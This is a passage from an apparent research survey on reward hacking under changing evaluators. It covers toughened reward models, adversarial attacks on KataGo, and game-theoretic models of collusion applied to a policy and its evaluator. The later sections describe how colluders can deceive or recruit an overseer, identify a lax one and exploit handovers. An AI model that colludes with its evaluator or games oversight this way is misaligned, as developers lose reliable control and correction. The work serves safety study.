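A reward of 1 corresponds to D = 0.63, so in the second phase the discriminator is updated only when it rates the strategy's sequences as more likely real than fake. It was updated 40 times in the first phase and only 27 times in the remaining 800 steps, or about once every 30 steps, so the evaluator was unchanged for most of the run. This is compatible with the earlier result that a fast evaluator can make training settle. In the running example, honest work still scores visibly higher when the evaluator always catches the more common exploit, whereas a discriminator that rejects everything gives the strategy almost no information about how to improve.

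On melodies from the test set, adding the discriminator raised the effective number of distinct chord patterns from 20.8 to 26.6, compared with 27.9 in the real songs. The share of time the melody note belonged to the chord rose slightly, from 0.476 to 0.497. Averages over three seeds showed a similar gain in diversity. Twelve musicians also judged that the system adapted faster and gave them more control than an earlier system trained without a discriminator, though the two systems also differed in their training data. The argument for the update schedule rests mainly on earlier research on GANs, so these results support the method as a whole more than they support the particular thresholds.

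The fixed rewards were still needed alongside the discriminator. When Wu and colleagues removed the rule-based penalties, the policy began to produce sequences that weren't valid chords, despite the discriminator. Doubling the discriminator's weight lowered the match with the melody from 0.497 to 0.456, because it trained the policy more toward resembling real songs and less toward following the one being played.

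### Preparing the evaluator in advance

Another option is to look for exploits before the strategy does. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, trained a reward model on deliberately damaged responses and then left it fixed while the strategy trained. They misspelled or duplicated words, swapped in tokens chosen to raise the score, or inserted an unrelated sentence. If s is the original response's score and s′ the damaged one's, they added to the loss a multiple of

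$$\max(0,\ s'-s)^2$$

so the reward model incurs a cost only when it prefers the damaged version. Nobody has to label the damaged responses, because damage shouldn't make a response better. Their combined method also trained the model to tolerate small disturbances to its numerical representation of each token.

To test the result, they repeatedly edited a rejected response until it outscored the preferred one, with up to 512 edits. For a reward model with 3 billion parameters, the attacks succeeded this often:

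| Kind of edit | Ordinary reward model | After combined training |
|---|---|---|
| Simple changes to characters and words | 93.3% | 62.7% |
| Token swaps guided by the model's gradients | 95.3% | 64.7% |
| Plausible word swaps proposed by a language model | 99.3% | 97.0% |

The plausible swaps almost always succeeded eventually, but they needed an average of 83 edits instead of 49. Inserting unrelated sentences succeeded only 2.33% of the time against the ordinary model, and combined training reduced that to 0.03%. A defense against one kind of attack often failed against others, so Tamber and colleagues combined several.

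Tamber and colleagues then trained policies with 8 billion parameters against both the original and the toughened reward model. A separate language model preferred the responses of the policy trained with the toughened model in about 46% of comparisons and those of the other policy in 40% to 43%, depending on the strength of the KL penalty. The policy trained with the toughened model also stayed closer to its starting point. Tamber and colleagues interpret this as less reward hacking, which is plausible, but they compared finished policies and didn't track a true score during training, so the toughened model may have delayed overoptimisation without preventing it. If the pattern that Lyu and colleagues found applies here, halving the rate at which an evaluator accepts an exploit would only double the time before the exploit takes over.

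### Attack and defence in Go

In Go, the rules decide who has won, whereas experiments with language models leave some doubt about which response is really better. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo serves as the evaluator here, and a win against it is a proxy for playing well. Its strength depends on how many positions it searches before each move.

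The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search by getting it to pass too early. Training this adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule to KataGo that forbade such passes and trained another adversary, which won by getting KataGo to lose a large ring of stones. It won all 1,048 test games against the repaired program without search, and 95.7% at 4,096 visits, where KataGo is stronger than the best human players. Even at 10 million visits, the original KataGo lost 72% of its games to this second adversary. Both adversaries lose to human amateurs, so they beat KataGo by exploiting its weaknesses, not by playing Go well.

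KataGo had also learned against a moving target, since it trains by playing copies of itself. Idealised self-play converges to an equilibrium in which no opponent can exploit the player, but years of self-play did not remove the flaw in KataGo. An opponent that learns from the same games and chooses moves in the same way may rarely reach the positions where the flaw matters.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested whether retraining could remove the exploit. Since December 2022, KataGo's developer had been starting some of its training games from ring positions, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent. The updated program never lost to the original adversary, so Tseng and colleagues trained new adversaries against the updated program.

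They also ran their own nine-round contest. In each round, KataGo trained until its win rate levelled off, with 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then trained against the new KataGo. These are the results of the later attacks:

| KataGo's defence | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, up to December 2023 | Makes KataGo give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
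| Ring positions, up to December 2023 | A retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, plus positions from both attacks above, up to May 2024 | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | The ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | A new attacker from an early checkpoint | 512 | 81% |

In each round, KataGo quickly came to win more than 95% of its games against the latest attacker at 256 visits, and the final version could beat every attacker from the earlier rounds. But finding a new exploit still took relatively little computing power. The new attacker in the last row used less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the defender. The defence did have some value, since this attacker did much worse when KataGo searched more deeply.

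Most of the successful attacks were versions of the same trick, differing in the size of the ring or the stones inside it. A human who understands one version can defend against the others, but KataGo apparently had to learn each separately. The number of retraining rounds needed therefore depends on how far each correction generalises, and a few underlying flaws can lead to new exploits for a very long time.

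Tseng and colleagues also trained a professional-level Go program built on a vision transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network, and ring attacks beat it too. They suspect that self-play causes the weakness in both programs.

The attackers in the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds of the contest did relatively badly against their own defenders because they had got stuck in training. This became clear when the ninth attacker easily beat the same defenders. Without that result, the earlier ones might have looked like a sign that the defence was working. A developer whose attacks stop succeeding should therefore train a fresh attacker from a different starting point before trusting the evaluator.

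### When old exploits work again

An evaluator trained only on recent behaviour can lose the ability to detect exploits that the strategy no longer uses. Each training step changes parameters that its older judgements depended on, and without old examples nothing reverses those changes. The strategy can then return to an exploit that the developer thought was gone.

Unlike the evaluator in the running example, a reward model can learn to give low scores to both A and B at the same time, provided that its training data still contain both. Suppose an exploit appears in 2% of the first round's 1,000 comparisons and then disappears. Pooling all the data keeps all 20 examples in every later training set. An even sample of 1,000 comparisons from four rounds keeps about five, and training on only the latest round keeps none. This may partly explain why pooling worked best for Wolf and colleagues,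 although the larger amount of data could also explain it. Pooling requires more training, because the reward models in their four rounds train on 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 comparisons, or 10,000 in total instead of 4,000.

The Go contest offers more direct evidence on forgetting, because Tseng and colleagues played every version of KataGo against every attacker. They attribute the final version's success against earlier attackers to a training window long enough to hold games from all the previous rounds. The attackers had too short a window for that, but they could still beat older versions of KataGo. Losing old data therefore doesn't always cause forgetting, and it may not matter if the newest skill also works in the old situations.

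The system drops an evolving penalty when none of the sampled responses triggers it. In the story-writing run, the system added a penalty for excessive length at step 25, dropped it, and had to add it again at step 45. Keeping old penalties would prevent this, but the judge would have a longer list to check. The music discriminator also keeps no record of old exploits. Its examples of fake sequences come from the current strategy, so the real songs are its only lasting standard of comparison.

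### Networks that stop learning

Retraining can also fail because a network becomes worse at learning new tasks, which researchers call loss of plasticity. This differs from forgetting, in which the network learns the new task but loses the old one.

In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) tested an extreme case by training an agent very heavily on its first few observations before letting it continue normally. The agent never recovered. In another test, a newly initialised agent learned the task well from data that a failing agent had collected, so the fault lay in the old network, not the data. As a remedy, they reset part or all of the network at intervals while keeping the stored data. Performance dropped briefly after each reset but was usually better in the long run, on both video games and simulated robots.

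Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) studied much longer sequences in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, training networks to tell apart one pair of image classes after another, for thousands of pairs. With ordinary training, networks that had begun well ended up doing about as badly as a simple linear model, or worse. Penalising large weights reduced the problem, as did their method, continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a small number of the network's least-used units.

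In a shifting-target scheme, the effect of losing plasticity depends on which network loses it. A strategy that can't learn may keep using an exploit long after the evaluator has begun to penalise it. If the evaluator can't learn, it will miss new exploits however many labelled examples the developer provides. Switching evaluators quickly, as advised earlier, could worsen the strategy's loss of plasticity because its target changes more often in the same number of steps.

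The experiments in this section give little direct evidence of loss of plasticity. The strategies that failed to recover in Wolf and colleagues' study had low entropy, which can prevent learning even in a network that could otherwise learn. KataGo went through nine rounds of retraining without a restart and still learned to beat each new attacker, but nine changes may be too few to matter, since Dohare and colleagues used thousands. The best configuration that Wolf and colleagues found resembles the remedy of Nikishin and colleagues, because it restarts both networks every round and keeps all the data. It would guard against loss of plasticity, low entropy and forgetting together, so we can't tell from its success which was the main threat.

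### What stays fixed

In all these experiments, something outside the contest between strategy and evaluator stays the same and determines what counts as a correction:

| Study | What changes | Fixed standard | What could escape correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf and colleagues | The reward model, every round | A larger reward model's preferences | Responses that also fool the larger model |
| Baldo and colleagues | The list of penalties | A language model's view of what counts as a flaw | Flaws it overlooks or takes for quality |
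| Wu and colleagues | The discriminator | A collection of real songs | Realistic chords that don't suit the melody, unless the other rewards catch them |
| Tamber and colleagues | The reward model, before the run only | Preference data, and the rule that damage never improves a response | Exploits that don't resemble the damage used in training |
| Tseng and colleagues | KataGo and its attackers | The rules of Go | Nothing, once the game has been played |

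Wolf and colleagues used the same gold model to label the data and to measure the outcome, so any exploit that the gold model wrongly scored highly would appear in their results as an improvement. Human labellers would have weaknesses too, and collecting 1,000 new comparisons per round from them would cost far more.

In Go, attackers still found new ways to beat KataGo after nine rounds. Every game gave KataGo a correct verdict that took almost no effort to obtain, so the quality of the verdicts can't explain the attackers' success. The verdicts covered only positions reached in play, and KataGo generalised too narrowly from those to the rest. A developer who retrains a reward model for a language model faces the same coverage problem, with less reliable verdicts.

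## When collusion can be sustained in a repeated game

So far, the strategy and the evaluator have mostly worked against each other. If their interests partly agree, each may do better by going easy on the other, to the developer's detriment. Economists have long studied the same problem in firms that keep prices high at their customers' expense without an enforceable contract. The threat of punishment holds such an arrangement together, so changing the market or the partners breaks it up only if the change weakens that threat.

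### The grim-trigger condition

Suppose two firms each set a high or a low price in every period. Each cell gives firm 1's profit, then firm 2's:

| | Firm 2: high | Firm 2: low |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1: high | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Firm 1: low | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single period, the low price earns more whatever the other firm does, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to set it. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Repetition lets each firm retaliate. Under a rule called grim trigger, each firm sets the high price until either has set the low one, and then sets the low price forever.

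Let δ be the discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 that a firm puts on the next period's profit relative to this period's. Colluding forever is worth 3/(1 − δ). Undercutting is worth 5 now and 1 in every later period. Collusion therefore holds when

$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \ge 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}, \qquad\text{or in general}\qquad \delta \ge \frac{\text{deviation}-\text{collusion}}{\text{deviation}-\text{punishment}}$$

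Here the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. The argument comes from Friedman (1971), *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*. The threat of punishment is credible because each firm's best reply to the other's low price is to charge the low price too, so neither would gain by ending the punishment alone.

Collusion is harder to sustain with more firms. Suppose N firms share a monopoly profit equally, a firm that undercuts the others takes all of it, and the price war that follows leaves no profit. Collusion then requires a discount factor of at least (N − 1)/N, which is 0.9 for ten firms.

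Slow detection has a similar effect. If the other firm notices the low price only after L periods, the undercutter gains 2 in each of those periods and then loses 2 in every later one, so the condition becomes δ^L ≥ 0.5. Firms with a discount factor of 0.9 can tolerate a delay of six periods but not seven.

### What the folk theorem covers

Friedman's argument works for any outcome that gives every player more than a one-shot Nash equilibrium, if the players are patient enough. The folk theorem covers more outcomes because it replaces the Nash payoff with each player's minimax payoff, the lowest payoff the others can force on a player who responds as well as possible. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, prove that two sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible pair of average payoffs above their minimax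 payoffs, using only threats they would be willing to carry out.

In the example above, the stronger theorem adds nothing because the minimax payoff equals the price-war payoff of 1, but it does add something when firms choose quantities. Suppose two firms with no costs face a price of 1 minus their total output. In the one-shot equilibrium, each earns 1/9. If one firm commits to its output first, it earns 1/8 and the other earns 1/16. Friedman's threat can't sustain this outcome, because the firm earning 1/16 would prefer to return to 1/9. But its rival can sustain it by threatening to produce enough to push the price, and so the firm's profit, to zero.

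Flooding the market also hurts the punisher, so Fudenberg and Maskin have both players punish for a limited number of periods and then return to the agreement. Anyone who fails to take part faces further punishment. With three or more players, the proof requires that their payoffs vary independently enough for the group to reward those who carry out a punishment.

The theorem shows that patient players could sustain many different outcomes. In the pricing example, they could average 3 each or 1.1 each. They could also agree that firm 1 undercuts in every second period while firm 2 keeps its price high, for averages of about 4 and 1.5. Setting the low price forever is an equilibrium too. The theorem does not predict which of these the players will choose, how they would agree on it, or whether a learning algorithm would find it.

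### When the relationship may end

Now suppose that after each period the relationship ends with probability h, and that what the firms earn afterwards doesn't depend on how they behaved before. A punishment in the next period then matters only if the relationship is still going, so the effective discount factor is δ(1 − h). The condition becomes

$$\delta(1-h) \ge 0.5$$

With h = 0.3, the firms need a discount factor of at least 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. Firms with a discount factor of 0.9 can tolerate a break-up probability of up to about 0.44, at which point their relationship lasts only 2.25 periods on average. The limit depends heavily on how much a firm can gain by undercutting:

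| Profit from undercutting | Discount factor needed without break-ups | Highest tolerable h at δ = 0.9 | Average relationship at that h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 1.6 periods |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 2.25 periods |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.14 | 7.4 periods |
| 25 | 0.92 | Collusion fails even at h = 0 | None |

Frequent break-ups also make collusion more vulnerable to slow detection. At a discount factor of 0.9 without break-ups, collusion survives a detection delay of six periods. Adding a break-up probability of 0.1 cuts this to three.

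The calculation applies to any event that erases the memory of past behaviour, even if the same two firms carry on. If each change of market rules comes with an amnesty, the probability of a change replaces h. Replacing a firm's manager has no effect if the successor keeps to the agreement and still punishes past undercutting. A firm that could choose to leave after undercutting and start again with an unsuspecting partner would earn 5 every period, so it would undercut whatever its discount factor.

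In theory, a known end date undermines collusion far more than a random one. In the last period, neither firm has future profits to protect, so both set the low price. Nothing they do in the second-to-last period can change that, so both set the low price then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Firms therefore cannot sustain collusion if their relationship will certainly end after ten periods. If it instead ends with probability 0.1 each period, it still lasts ten periods on average, but they can sustain collusion for any discount factor above about 0.56.

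Small changes in the assumptions can prevent this unravelling. Fudenberg and Maskin note that experiments and anecdotes suggest people often cooperate when the end is known but distant. They prove that a small chance that the other player is "irrational" can restore nearly every outcome of the infinite game, given enough periods. They also cite work showing that players can collude despite a fixed end when the one-shot game has several equilibria, because they can threaten to finish on a bad one. A developer who announces when an evaluator will be retired therefore can't rely on unravelling to prevent collusion, especially if the systems don't reason backwards from the end.

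### Collusion when demand rises and falls

Markets also change while the same firms stay in them. *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1984; journal version 1986) models firms that see current demand before they set prices. Demand in each period is an independent draw from the same distribution, and the firms have constant unit costs. If each firm's share of the collusive profit is Π, a firm that slightly undercuts the N − 1 others captures the whole market and earns NΠ, a gain of (N − 1)Π.

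The punishment is a price equal to cost forever, which costs the firm all its future collusive profits. Because current demand carries no information about future demand, the value K of those lost profits is the same in booms and slumps, while the gain from undercutting is larger in a boom. Collusion therefore holds only while

$$(N-1)\,\Pi \le K$$

When the monopoly profit would violate this condition, the firms lower their prices until Π equals K/(N − 1). No firm undercuts the others, and no punishment occurs. Above a cutoff level of demand, the collusive price falls as demand rises.

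Take two firms that would each earn a monopoly profit of 1 in a slump and 3 in a boom, with the two equally likely. With steady demand they would need a discount factor of 0.5. To earn the full monopoly profit in both states, they need

$$3 \le \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\times 2$$

or δ ≥ 0.6. At 0.55 they can still earn 1 in a slump, but only about 1.57 in a boom. If the boom simply triples the number of customers, each with the same linear demand, and the firms have no costs, they have to cut the boom price to about a third of the slump price. Customers benefit, yet the firms still collude in every period.

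The firms can collude here only because they can set prices between cost and the monopoly price. If they had to choose one or the other, they couldn't collude even in slumps, because future slump profits alone would be too small to deter undercutting. Demand swings therefore harm a rigid agreement more than a flexible one.

Rotemberg and Saloner remark that permanent punishments are less convincing when an industry's members change over time. They account for this by using lower discount factors in their numerical examples, which is the same adjustment as the break-up calculation.

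In *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior*, Haltiwanger and Harrington (1991) drop the assumption that each period's demand is independent of the last. Real booms and slumps last for a while, so current demand affects what firms expect to lose from a price war. Suppose the monopoly profits above follow a fixed cycle of two boom periods and two slump periods, and the discount factor is 0.7. Undercutting gains a firm 3 in either boom period. It costs the firm about 4.81 in future profits in the first boom period, which is followed by another boom, but only 3.87 in the second, which is followed by a slump. The threat of a price war is therefore a weaker deterrent just before demand falls.

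This is why Haltiwanger and Harrington find that collusion is hardest in recessions, even though the gain from undercutting peaks in booms. In their model, firms charge less when demand is falling than when it is rising, even at the same level of demand. The result partly reflects the assumption that a price war leaves no profit. If weak demand also lowers what firms earn in a price war, starting one when demand is falling may cost them just as much as starting one when it is rising.

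The evidence is mixed. Rotemberg and Saloner point to cement, whose price tended to rise in recessions and fall in booms. *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, which examines US manufacturing industries, finds little sign of price wars in concentrated industries in either booms or recessions. But it finds that prices moved more strongly against the business cycle in industries with high margins, as Rotemberg and Saloner's model predicts.

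### Changes that players can see coming and going

Demand in these models changes regardless of what the firms do. In a stochastic game, the current state determines the payoffs, but the players' actions can also affect the next state. For example, a firm's investment might change next year's capacity.

Dutta proved a folk theorem for such games in 1995, for players who observe both the state and one another's actions. The theorem requires that the starting state not affect the long-run average payoffs the players can reach, or the lowest long-run average the others can force on each player. The payoffs must also vary enough across outcomes that the group can punish one player without punishing everyone equally.

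Vieille, Hörner and colleagues (2011) extend the theorem in *Recursive Methods in Discounted Stochastic Games* to players who see the state but only noisy public signals of one another's actions. Their main sufficient condition for the starting state not to matter is irreducibility, which means that play can get from any state to any other under any rule that players base on the current state. They also need a rank condition, roughly that the signal and the next state together let players distinguish between different deviations. If both hold, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs above the minimax level.

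A break-up violates irreducibility because the players can't return from it. This makes a large difference. Suppose that instead of ending the relationship, changes in the market merely suspend collusion, so that the high price is possible only in a random share g of periods and both firms earn 1 in the others. Undercutting still gains 2, but now costs 2 only in a share g of later periods, so the condition is

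$$\delta \ge \frac{1}{1+g}$$

If collusion is possible in only one period in ten, firms need a discount factor of about 0.91 to sustain it. Firms with a discount factor of 0.95 would therefore keep colluding whenever they could, even though a 50% chance of a break-up after each period would stop them from colluding. Suspending collusion 90% of the time protects customers during the suspensions, but patient colluders can wait for the old conditions to return, much as a strategy with memory can go back to an old exploit when its evaluator returns.

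### When firms can't see who undercut

The firms discussed so far could observe each other's behaviour. In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, Green and Porter (1984) assume that firms choose quantities in secret and see only the market price, which depends on total output and an unobserved random demand shock. A low price can mean either that a firm has overproduced or that demand is weak.

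The firms agree on a trigger price and restrict output until the market price falls below it. They then fight a price war, producing the one-shot equilibrium quantities for a fixed number of periods, before resuming collusion.

The payoffs from the earlier example, read as averages, show how accurate the signal must be. Let q be the probability of triggering a war when both firms comply, q′ the probability when one deviates, and w the length of a war. Compared with permanent competition, the agreement is worth

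$$W = \frac{2}{1-\delta+q\,\delta(1-\delta^{w})}$$

Deviating gains 2 at once and raises the probability of losing δ(1 − δ^w)W by q′ − q. Collusion therefore holds when

$$\delta(1-\delta^{w})(q'-2q) \ge 1-\delta$$

For these payoffs, collusion can be sustained only if deviation more than doubles the chance of a war. Suppose compliance triggers a war 2.5% of the time and deviation 30% of the time. Firms with a discount factor of 0.9 can then collude if each war lasts at least six periods. If the price is noisier and deviation triggers a war only 15% of the time, even permanent wars can't sustain the agreement, although deviation is still six times as likely as compliance to trigger one.

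Price wars happen in equilibrium even though nobody cheats. The firms can work out that no one had a reason to overproduce, so they know that the low price came from weak demand. They start the war anyway, because otherwise overproducing would be profitable. Green and Porter argue that recurring price wars may therefore sustain collusion, and that economists had misread them as evidence that it keeps failing. In their numerical example, prices are weekly, each week of collusion has a 2.5% chance of triggering a war, and each war lasts ten weeks. The firms then have about one war a year and collude 80% of the time. Porter's estimates for a US railroad cartel in the 1880s were close to these numbers.

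Green and Porter list conditions for their model that matter when the market changes. The industry must be stable enough for firms to hold accurate expectations, and all firms must see the same signal so that they agree on whether a price war is under way. They also consider an explicit agreement more likely than a tacit one, because the firms have to coordinate so closely.

Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti generalised the model in 1990. They split each player's payoff into current earnings and expected future earnings, which depend on the signal. A set of payoffs is sustainable if every payoff in it can be built from a current action and promised future payoffs that also lie in the set. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin used this approach in 1994 to prove a folk theorem with noisy public signals. The theorem requires signals that let the players tell one player's deviations from another's, so that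 they can shift future profits from the likely deviator to the others instead of starting a price war that hurts everyone.

### How quick reactions can destroy collusion

When firms observe each other perfectly, reacting faster makes collusion easier because an undercutter gains for less time before the punishment starts. With noisy observation the opposite can happen. Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2007), in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, prove that in a market with two firms, the highest profits they can sustain fall to the one-shot equilibrium level as the time between decisions goes to zero, provided that:

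- news arrives continuously, without sudden events
- firms can respond to it quickly
- the signal depends only on total output, and so doesn't identify who overproduced

Suppose firms decide once every Δ units of time. The gain from overproducing for one period is proportional to Δ, so the increase in the probability of a price war needed to deter it is also proportional to Δ. But the average price over a short period is very noisy, with a variance proportional to 1/Δ, so the firms have to set a cutoff that produces many false alarms. Sannikov and Skrzypacz prove that, as Δ shrinks, the chance of a false alarm in each period falls hardly faster than √Δ, while the gain from colluding for one period falls in proportion to Δ. When Δ is small enough, the firms lose more from false alarms than they gain from colluding.

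For example, suppose overproducing for one unit of time lowers the average price by one standard deviation, and deterring it requires that overproducing in a period raise the chance of a price war by Δ, the length of the period. If the firms decide 100 times per unit of time, the best cutoff gives a false alarm in about 4.3% of periods, or about four false alarms per unit of time. If they decide 10,000 times, the share of periods with a false alarm falls to 0.33%, but the number of false alarms per unit of time rises to about 33.

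Waiting would let the firms pool more price data before deciding whether to start a price war. But a firm that can change its output in the meantime will respond to prices as they arrive. After a few high prices, it can overproduce with little risk of a war, and after low ones it can cut back to prevent one. Each firm also expects the other to share the cost of preventing a war, so both overproduce from the start.

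Shifting profits between the firms doesn't help them collude. Suppose one firm produces the monopoly output while the other produces nothing, and they swap roles from time to time. To stop the idle firm from producing, they could postpone the swap whenever the price falls. But then the active firm would overproduce to lower the price and keep its role. Sannikov and Skrzypacz prove that even enforceable payments between the firms based on the price can't fix this.

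By contrast, if the time between decisions stays fixed, sufficiently patient firms can come close to perfect collusion. Some collusion can also survive very frequent decisions if firms get their news through sudden events that are more likely after a deviation. Colluders therefore do best with a moderate interval between decisions.

Colluders can change the conditions, as producers of the amino acid lysine did. They first tried to agree on a target price, but the price kept falling and they couldn't tell who was responsible. They then had a trade association collect each company's output figures every month, and required any company that sold more than its quota to buy from those that had sold less. The theorem no longer applied, because the companies could now see who had deviated and received information monthly instead of continuously.

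### New partners every period

Replacing a firm's partner every period may not remove the threat of retaliation. If the firm never meets the same partner twice, its victim can't punish it, but in a finite population others may do so without knowing what happened. Kandori (1992) and Ellison (1994) analysed populations in which players meet in random pairs each period and can't recognise one another.

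Suppose everyone starts with the high price, and anyone who meets a low price punishes by setting the low price from then on. After one deviation, the victim punishes their next partner, who then starts punishing too. The number of punishers nearly doubles each period at first. In a population of 100, about half are punishing six periods after the deviation, and nearly everyone is after nine.

The original deviator earns 5 from each partner who is still setting the high price and 1 from each who is punishing, compared with 3 for never having deviated. It therefore starts to lose once more than half of its possible partners are punishing. For larger populations, the thresholds below assume that the punishment spreads at its average pace:

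| Population | Discount factor needed to deter a deviation |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.69 |
| 100 | About 0.89 |
| 1,000 | About 0.93 |

A discount factor of 0.9 is therefore enough to deter deviation among 100 anonymous players who change partners every period. The punishment spreads so fast that a tenfold increase in the population adds only about three periods to the delay.

Besides deterring the first deviation, the arrangement must make players who meet a low price willing to pass it on. A very patient player might prefer to keep setting the high price to slow the spread. Kandori's proof therefore requires that players lose enough by setting the high price against a low one. Ellison removed this requirement by letting players observe a shared random signal that occasionally ends the punishment and returns everyone to the high price. This also makes collusion less fragile, because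 without some way to end the punishment, one mistaken low price, or one newcomer who doesn't know the custom, would destroy collusion throughout the population.

Kandori also showed that collusion can be sustained under much weaker conditions when players carry a label recording their past behaviour. A new partner can then immediately punish a player for deviating against someone else, which removes the delay that makes collusion difficult to sustain in large populations. Rotating partners may therefore do very little to prevent collusion if they can read one another's records.

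### Which changes weaken the threat

Collusion needs a shared future, a visible link between deviation and punishment, and agreement on what counts as a deviation. Changes differ in which of these they damage:

| Change | What it damages | Effect on collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Random replacement, with the past forgotten | The shared future | Requires δ(1 − h) ≥ 0.5 in the example |
| A known end date | The shared future | Unravels from the last period, in theory |
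| Noisier signals of what others did | Observation | Brings price wars, and ends collusion if the noise is large enough |
| Anonymous partners in a finite population | Observation | Delays punishment, so players need more patience |
| New conditions under which the old agreement is ambiguous | Shared expectations | Players must find a new agreement |
| Visible changes in demand that keep recurring | None of these | Lowers some prices, but patient firms go on colluding |
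| New partners who inherit the agreement and the records | None of these | Little or none |

Unlike the other mechanisms, breaking shared expectations can stop collusion even between players patient enough to sustain it. Suppose a product is redesigned, and one firm now thinks the agreed price is 10 while the other thinks it is 9. The first firm sees a price of 9 as undercutting and retaliates, although neither meant to cheat. The folk theorem allows many equilibria, which makes collusion harder here because the firms have to settle on the same one again after every change.

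If, after each change, the firms face four equally plausible agreements, choose independently, and can't correct a mismatch until the next change, they collude only a quarter of the time. If they can talk, or if one agreement stands out, the change disrupts their collusion little.

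## Colluding against an overseer who changes

Colluders often have to deal with an overseer as well as stop one another from defecting. Cartels face competition authorities, companies face auditors, and a trained strategy faces its evaluator. Colluders can deceive the overseer or recruit it by sharing the gains. If they have deceived it, replacing it changes the chance of detection, and may lower it if the new overseer knows less. If they have recruited it, they have to recruit its replacement from scratch.

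### What detection adds to the calculation

Take the two firms from the previous section, which earn 3 each by colluding, 5 by undercutting and 1 in a price war, with a discount factor of 0.9. Now suppose an authority detects the cartel with probability p in each period. Each firm then pays a fine of 5, and they never collude again. The value V of colluding satisfies

$$V = 3 - 5p + 0.9\,[(1-p)V + 10p], \qquad\text{so}\qquad V = \frac{3+4p}{0.1+0.9p}$$

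where 10 is the value of competing forever. A firm that undercuts risks the fine once more and then competes, which is worth 14 − 5p.

| Chance of detection | Colluding | Undercutting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| 0.2 | 13.6 | 13.0 |
| 0.3 | 11.4 | 12.5 |

Collusion fails once p exceeds about 0.23. At p = 0.3, both firms would still rather collude than compete forever, but neither can trust the other to keep to the agreement.

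Detection brings a fine and also shortens the time the firms can expect to collude. At p = 0.3, the cartel would survive either measure alone but not both together. If the authority fined the firms but let them carry on, colluding would be worth 15, compared with 12.5 for undercutting. If it broke up the cartel without a fine, colluding would be worth 15.4, compared with 14 for undercutting.

Now suppose two officials share the work, and a coin flip decides who is on duty each period. One never detects collusion, and the other detects it 60% of the time. If the firms can't tell who is on duty, they face an average detection risk of 30% and collusion fails. If they can tell, they collude only when the lax official is on duty. At the start of such a period, this strategy is worth 21, compared with 14 for undercutting.

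Long postings also let colluders work out which official they face. If the coin flip instead decides who serves for years, three periods of undetected collusion raise the probability that the lax official is in charge from 50% to 94%. Frequent, unannounced replacement therefore helps against deception when overseers differ in what they catch.

### Cartels that try not to look suspicious

So far p has not depended on what the firms do. In *Optimal Cartel Pricing in the Presence of an Antitrust Authority*, Harrington (2005) makes the risk of detection rise with the size of the price change from one period to the next. The cartel then raises its price gradually towards a long-run level. Harrington first tried making the risk depend only on the price level, but then the price jumped at once and later declined, unlike the prices of real cartels in citric acid, graphite electrodes and bromine.

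The penalty in the model has a fixed fine and damages that depend on the price. Let π be a firm's profit, x the damages it incurs in one period, γ the multiple of those damages that it would have to pay, β the share of past damages that customers can still prove a period later, and φ the risk of detection when the price is steady. The long-run price P then satisfies

$$\pi'(P) = \frac{\delta\varphi\gamma}{1-\delta\beta(1-\varphi)}\; x'(P)$$

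The left side is the extra profit from a slightly higher price, and the right side is the extra damages the firm expects to pay. The fixed fine doesn't appear because, once the price has settled, a tiny price change barely affects the risk of detection and so barely affects the expected fine. A large fine may slow the price rise or stop the cartel from forming, but it doesn't lower the price a surviving cartel settles on.

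Damages lower the long-run price, but a stricter benchmark can make the reduction smaller. Suppose customers buy 1,000 − P units, production costs nothing, and the fraction in the formula is 0.2. If the court takes 200 as the competitive price, the cartel settles at 475 instead of the monopoly price of 500. If the court adopts a stricter benchmark of 100, the cartel settles at 487.5. The stricter benchmark increases the damages on each unit sold, so the cartel raises its price and sells fewer units.

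Replacing the overseer could backfire in this model, where buyers compare the current price only with the previous one. A newcomer without the old records would take the cartel's price as normal, and the firms could use the handover to raise it. A newcomer helps more if they bring their own estimate of the competitive price. Replacing officials also leaves other sources of detection unchanged. Harrington cites a study in which complaints by customers or government agencies exposed 13 of 49 cartels.

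*Cartel pricing dynamics in the presence of an antitrust authority* (Harrington, 2004) adds the condition that no firm gains by cheating. In the main numerical example, four firms raise their price from 20 to 37 over 13 periods, and would have raised it to 46 if they could trust one another. In another example, the price climbs from 20 to over 45, then falls by about a tenth of the increase. Potential damages grow as the cartel continues, and leaving reduces the chance of having to pay them. Cheating therefore becomes more tempting, and the firms have to lower the price to keep one another loyal.

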